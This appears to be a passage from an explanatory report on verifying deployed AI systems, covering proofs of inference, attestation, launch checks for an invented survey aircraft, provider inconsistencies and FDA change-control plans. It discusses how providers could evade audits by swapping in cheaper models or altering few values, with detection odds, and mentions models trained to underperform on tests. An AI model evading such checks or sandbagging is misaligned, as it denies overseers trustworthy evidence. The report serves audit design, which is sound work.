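A mathematical proof that a protocol is sound does not remove the need to trust the software that runs it. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the FlashProve protocol is sound. Help Net Security reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all match. The fast proof checker has no formal guarantee, though it agreed with a slower checker written in Lean on every test proof.

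### Checking a random part of the calculation

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that gives a weaker guarantee but requires much less computation. The developer commits to the output of every unit in the network. The verifier then picks a random path from one unit in the last layer back to the input, one layer at a time. For each unit on the path, the developer reveals the values that fed into it and their weights, and the verifier repeats the sum.

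With Llama-2-7B, the developer's commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388.3 seconds on the same computer. Checking took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM, but the proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes.

The method relies on the observation that models with clearly different outputs also differ in many internal values. In experiments, it distinguished the base version of Llama-2-7B from the chat version on every path tested. The researchers also tried to forge internal values for the chat version, and none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to accepting the forgeries. They stress that stronger attacks may exist.

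The method is much weaker against a cheat who changes very little. If someone alters one value in a layer of 4,096 units, checking a single path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of detecting it. A 95 percent chance would require about 12,300 paths. At 3.4 megabytes each, the proofs would total about 42 gigabytes, three times the size of the model's weights. Anchuri and colleagues describe full protection against arbitrary cheating as partly an open problem.

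Each check also reveals some of the weights, which is unacceptable if they must stay secret. Anchuri and colleagues suggest adding a zero-knowledge proof for only the chosen path, which they expect to be faster than a proof for the whole network.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses cryptographic proofs for a random sample of layers. If one of 80 layers is false and the sample covers eight, the verifier has a 10 percent chance of catching it. That chance falls if the developer can predict the sample or draw it again. The largest trial, on a model with 70 billion parameters, was a single run.

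An auditor can also ask for full proofs of a random share of the answers, as in IMMACULATE, another system that Scaramuzza and colleagues describe. If a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 1,000 answers, and each answer has a 1 percent chance of selection, the chance that none of them is selected is about 1 in 23,000. Like Token-DiFR, the method is much weaker for checking a single answer, since a provider who substitutes only one has a 99 percent chance of avoiding detection.

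### What outsiders still have to trust

| Method | Hides the weights from the auditor | Hides the test from the developer | Extra cost | What outsiders still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised test | Yes, if nobody copies the disk | Yes, on the same condition | Staff time and travel | The people in the room |
| Enclave | Yes | Yes | About 48 times the GPU's cost per token in the 2025 prototype | The chip maker and the enclave's software |
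| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | No | 72 to 94 times the GPU time for FlashProve | The cryptography and the checking program |
| Random path | Only partly | No | Milliseconds per answer | That cheating would affect many internal values |

Every method also requires outsiders to trust the test. A test program that ignores the model and always prints "pass" would receive a valid attestation, and a developer could prove that it ran correctly. In Attestable Audits, the regulator is supposed to prevent this by examining the program and the questions in advance, while the public sees only hashes of both.

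A poorly designed test is probably a more common problem than a faked one. If all 2,995 photographs came from morning flights, an enclave would still correctly sign a result of no failures, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm every score, even though the test included no photographs from later in the day.

A proof of which program was running would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, which Scaramuzza and colleagues cite as a reason to want stronger audits. The cars had the same software in the laboratory and on the road. Models can also be trained to underperform, and Petrie and colleagues call designing tests that work on such models a very difficult open problem. Their proposed chips might be able to confirm that no such training took place, but it would be hard to do this without revealing how the developer trains its models.

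Secrecy also makes a poor test harder to spot, because fewer people can examine it. Before the test runs, the auditor can publish the range of seasons, times of day and kinds of ground it covers, then release the photographs once a new set has replaced them. Anyone could then check the photographs against the signed hash and see whether any were taken at noon.

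## Checking the system at launch and deciding when a change voids the record

All the evidence so far concerns release 4 as the verifier examined it. Weeks may pass before the survey aircraft flies, and in the meantime a mechanic may replace the camera, an update may install a new driver, or somebody may lower the acceptance threshold. The last check before launch has to establish whether the aircraft's hardware, software and settings still match the record.

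### The last half hour before take-off

For the invented aircraft, the launch check could have five steps:

1. A program hashes every loaded file and compares the results with the signed manifest. A technician reads the serial numbers of the camera, laser scanner and processor.
2. The camera photographs a printed test card, and the scanner measures a ramp of known slope.
3. The operator compares the settings with the approved ones, then compares the weather, remaining daylight and planned height with the operating domain.
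4. The software scores 20 stored photographs, and a program compares the scores with those recorded during the tests.
5. A named person signs the release with a private key. The signature covers the manifest's root hash, the results of the other steps, the flight plan and the time.

The 20 photographs should enter the software at full size, so that the check includes the code that shrinks them. Some should score close to 0.90, where a small change in the arithmetic is most likely to flip a decision. The signature should expire after an hour or two, because a release signed in mid-afternoon doesn't cover a take-off at dusk.

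The map needs separate treatment because the developer has to keep updating it. If the manifest fixed the map's hash, the operator would have to choose between a failed check and an old map. The developer can instead sign each new map, and the manifest can specify whose signature the software accepts and how old the map may be.

### Secure boot and load-time attestation

The program that hashes the files in step 1 runs on the computer it is checking, and a tampered computer could print the expected hashes. Secure boot avoids this by starting from a public key and a small start-up program in the processor's read-only memory, which is very hard to change. That program checks the signature on the next one before running it, and so on through the operating system to the landing software and its weights. If a signature is wrong, the computer stops.

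Secure boot accepts anything the developer has signed, including release 3, unless the processor also stores the lowest release number it may run. Load-time attestation reports which version actually loaded. Before each program starts, a security chip updates a running value:

new value = hash of (old value + hash of the next program)

The final value depends on every program and their order, and software can't reset it without restarting the computer. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the final value so that no one can reuse an earlier signed statement.

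Attestation covers only the moment of loading, so it won't reveal a scratched lens or a setting that someone changes afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, which matters more for a weapon than for a survey aircraft.

### When a check fails minutes before launch

The operator and the verifier should agree in advance that any failed check means no launch, even if the mismatch is only in the settings file, because a crew with ten minutes left may be tempted to ignore it. After a failure, the crew may switch to another approved aircraft, or reload release 4 from a signed copy and repeat all five steps. They must not sign a new manifest that lists whatever is on the aircraft, because the check would then pass with no evidence to support it. The log should also keep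 the failed check, since a fault that disappears after a restart may return in flight.

Some flights, such as a search for missing hikers, can't wait. In those cases, someone other than the person waiting for the pictures could approve an exception, and the record should state which claim is no longer supported. If the map failed the check, the unsupported claim is the one about buildings, and the crew could keep the aircraft within gliding distance of fields that surveyors have approved.

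### Matching weights, different answers

The weights could pass all these checks while the system around them is faulty. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its language model Kimi K2, which many other companies run for customers. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot complains that the model's performance is inconsistent across these providers. Some reached only 61 to 72 percent similarity to a reference version in how they called tools, according to Moonshot figures cited by Karvonen and colleagues. A later company account, Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, traces many of the early complaints to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot then found less obvious differences between its own service and others, which it describes as widespread.

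vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's report on one such case, shows how large the effect can be. On a test of about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 successful tool calls, while the published model running on the vLLM software made 218. The software had left out the marker for the start of the model's answer, turned empty messages into stray text, and rejected some valid tool calls because of the format of their labels.

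Correcting the prompt template raised the number to about 1,000 (the report gives both 971 and 1,007) without changing the weights. Most of the remaining failures were calls that failed validation, and some were to tools the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service blocks those with a separate component. Part of the performance people credited to the model therefore came from software outside the weights file.

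Anthropic's servers had a similar problem in August and September 2025, which the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes to three infrastructure bugs. The postmortem denies that the company ever lowers quality to save capacity. One bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third made a fast search for the most probable next token return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Engineers exposed this third bug when they removed a workaround that had been hiding it, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

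Anthropic reports that its evaluations missed the decline, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. A short check can also miss a fault like the routing bug, which affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. If each request had the same independent chance of being affected, 20 test requests would have had a 15 percent chance of including an affected one at first and 97 percent in the worst hour. The real chance was probably lower, because the system tended to keep sending a user to the same server, so all 20 could have gone to a healthy one.

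Moonshot's remedy is a set of six tests for providers, all public except one on programming tasks. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes an adapted version of the tool-calling test, which sends a provider fixed prompts and compares the replies with recorded official ones, much like step 4 of the launch check. One of the six tests takes five minutes, but the full set took Kimi about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. An operator could run the full set after every change and the five-minute test before every launch.

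Customers who rent a model have only tests of this kind to rely on. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent in three months, with no public list of changes and no way to return to the earlier version.

### Five changes to the survey aircraft

A change doesn't have to void the whole record. The table below assumes that separate code, which none of the changes touches, enforces the 50-metre rule about buildings and the take-off limits. The table omits the identity claim because it fails after every change until someone signs and logs a new manifest.

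| Change | Claims that survive | Claims that need new tests | Claims that fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing the weights from 8 bits to 4 | Training; building rule; limits of use | Performance | Proofs about the old weights |
| New camera | Training; building rule | Performance; limits of use, if the software judges dusk or fog from the pictures | That the simulator's pictures match real ones |
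| Threshold lowered from 0.90 to 0.80 | Training; building rule; limits of use | Performance | That the network rejects a site because a proof keeps its score below 0.89 |
| Driver update | Training; building rule; limits of use | Performance | The rounding allowance in any proof |
| Retraining on new images | Building rule; limits of use | How often the aircraft needs its fallback site | Training; performance; proofs; findings about the network's internals |

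Retesting performance takes much more work for some changes than for others. Changing the threshold requires the least, because the log already contains the score for every test photograph and the verifier only has to recount the results. But if the developer chose 0.80 after looking at those scores, the verifier needs new photographs.

To check the driver change, the verifier can replay all the test photographs, grouped into the same batches as in flight. If every score matches exactly, the old result still applies. Compression will change the scores, so the verifier has to count the errors again, but can reuse the old photographs if the developer didn't use them to tune the conversion.

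Testing the new camera requires flights. The verifier could mount both cameras on one aircraft, photograph the same sites and compare the system's decisions. Retraining requires the most work because it needs a new training record and another full test on at least 299 unsafe sites.

Editing a prompt is more like retraining the model than like changing a threshold, though this aircraft has no prompt. Logged scores don't show what the model would have done with different instructions, so the verifier has to repeat every test of behaviour that the prompt could influence. Any rule that existed only in the old prompt no longer applies.

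Product settings can do similar damage. In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes and says its API was not affected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that the model's weights were also unaffected, and that each change reached different users at a different time, so users' reports didn't match. Developers should make one change at a time where they can, so a new fault has only one likely cause.

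### Approving changes in advance

If every update needs a full review, a developer may put off useful corrections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, offers a compromise called a predetermined change control plan, for which Congress wrote rules in 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains that a manufacturer submits the plan together with the device. The plan has three parts:

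- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for the data, retraining, tests, pass marks and release of the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The 2025 edition of the FDA's guidance keeps the same three parts.

One of the guidance's hypothetical examples resembles the case of the aircraft's new camera. A program analyses pictures of skin lesions, and its plan allows the manufacturer to add phones and tablets if their cameras meet a minimum specification and the program performs as well on them as before. Two more phones meet these conditions, so the manufacturer can support them without a new review. Adding a thermal camera requires a new review because the plan didn't mention that technology. Releasing a version for patients also requires one, because it brings risks that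 nobody assessed when the tool was meant for doctors.

A planned change also needs a new review if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. In another example, the maker of ventilator software retrains it as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard. That difference alone means the change needs a new FDA review. Departing from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell. The guidance recommends a small number of specific, testable changes, so "improve the network as needed" would be too vague.

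In an example about an alarm for unstable patients, the manufacturer must compare each retrained version with the original device, not with the previous update. Otherwise, five updates that each lost one percentage point could leave the device five points worse than the version the FDA examined. Similarly, under the U.S. Code, a company that seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version of the existing device cleared before any changes under the plan.

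The manufacturer runs the tests, which is a weakness from an independent verifier's point of view. The FDA reviews the method beforehand, but does not intend to use the manufacturer's next application to re-review changes that followed the plan. A stricter plan for the survey aircraft might allow retraining on new photographs of the same hill country up to four times a year, with the verifier running the test on photographs the developer has never seen. Flights over snow, or any change to the building rule, would need a new review.

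### Systems that keep learning

A system that keeps learning after deployment changes its own weights, so its logic state stops matching the record at the first update. The next launch check will fail unless someone has weakened the check so much that it no longer identifies the system.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, gives the main reasons for freezing military systems. Developers can test a static system on known scenarios, and commanders can judge the results. Certification describes a system at one point in time, so it means less as the system keeps learning. An enemy can also use camouflage or electronic warfare to distort the data that the system learns from. Areej asks for limits on where and when adaptive weapons may operate, with constant monitoring and a reliable way to switch them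 off, rather than a ban. The article warns about what could happen and gives no case of a weapon that has already adapted in combat.

The argument for updates is that a frozen network may get worse every year as the world changes, for example as solar panels spread and forests burn. The FDA counts learning from real-world data among the greatest potential benefits of machine learning. It is willing to consider plans for automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on how far they may go. It also asks whether the manufacturer has a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

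Tight limits on what an adaptive part may change can make it testable. Suppose the aircraft may adjust only a brightness correction, between 0.80 and 1.20 in steps of 0.01. That gives 41 possible settings, and the verifier can run every test photograph at each of them. A network that may change any of its weights has far too many possible settings to test this way.

Freezing the network during flight is the better choice for the survey aircraft. The aircraft almost never lands at the sites it scores, so the network gets almost no correct answers to learn from, and training on its own answers would reinforce its mistakes. The developer can collect photographs in flight, have surveyors check the sites, and retrain the network on the ground under an approved plan.

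### What the mission recorder must capture

The launch check shows the aircraft's state at take-off. To compare the flight with the record, an investigator also needs a recorder that can survive a crash. It should store the signed release and the attestation, then every restart, setting change, sensor fault and command from the ground. It should also log each landing decision in enough detail to replay it, and every time the run-time monitor overrode the network.

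The recorder also has to capture ordinary flying, because emergencies are too rare to show whether the mission resembled the tests. Saving one 60-megabyte photograph a second would fill 864 gigabytes in four hours, but saving one a minute would take only 14.4. The schedule has to be fixed, because a recorder that kept only photographs with odd scores would misrepresent the flight. Each photograph needs to be stored with the time, position, height and weather. If the test plan was based on 5 percent of flying being under a low sun and the recordings show 40 percent, the error rate measured in the tests no longer applies, even if nothing went wrong.

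After the flight, the verifier can run the network and the monitor on these photographs and the matching laser readings, and send surveyors to some of the sites that both accepted. This tests the system on real mission terrain without an emergency. Suppose the monitor overruled the network at 2 percent of sites in the tests but at 8 of 100 separate sites on the mission. If the true rate were still 2 percent, 8 or more overrulings would happen in only about one in a thousand such missions, so the operator should ground the aircraft until someone finds the reason.

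Before the flight, the operator also has to decide who may open the recordings, since the photographs may show people and their homes. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy rules kept its engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. The contract for the aircraft could let the verifier see all the recordings after a crash or a failed comparison, and only a random sample at other times.
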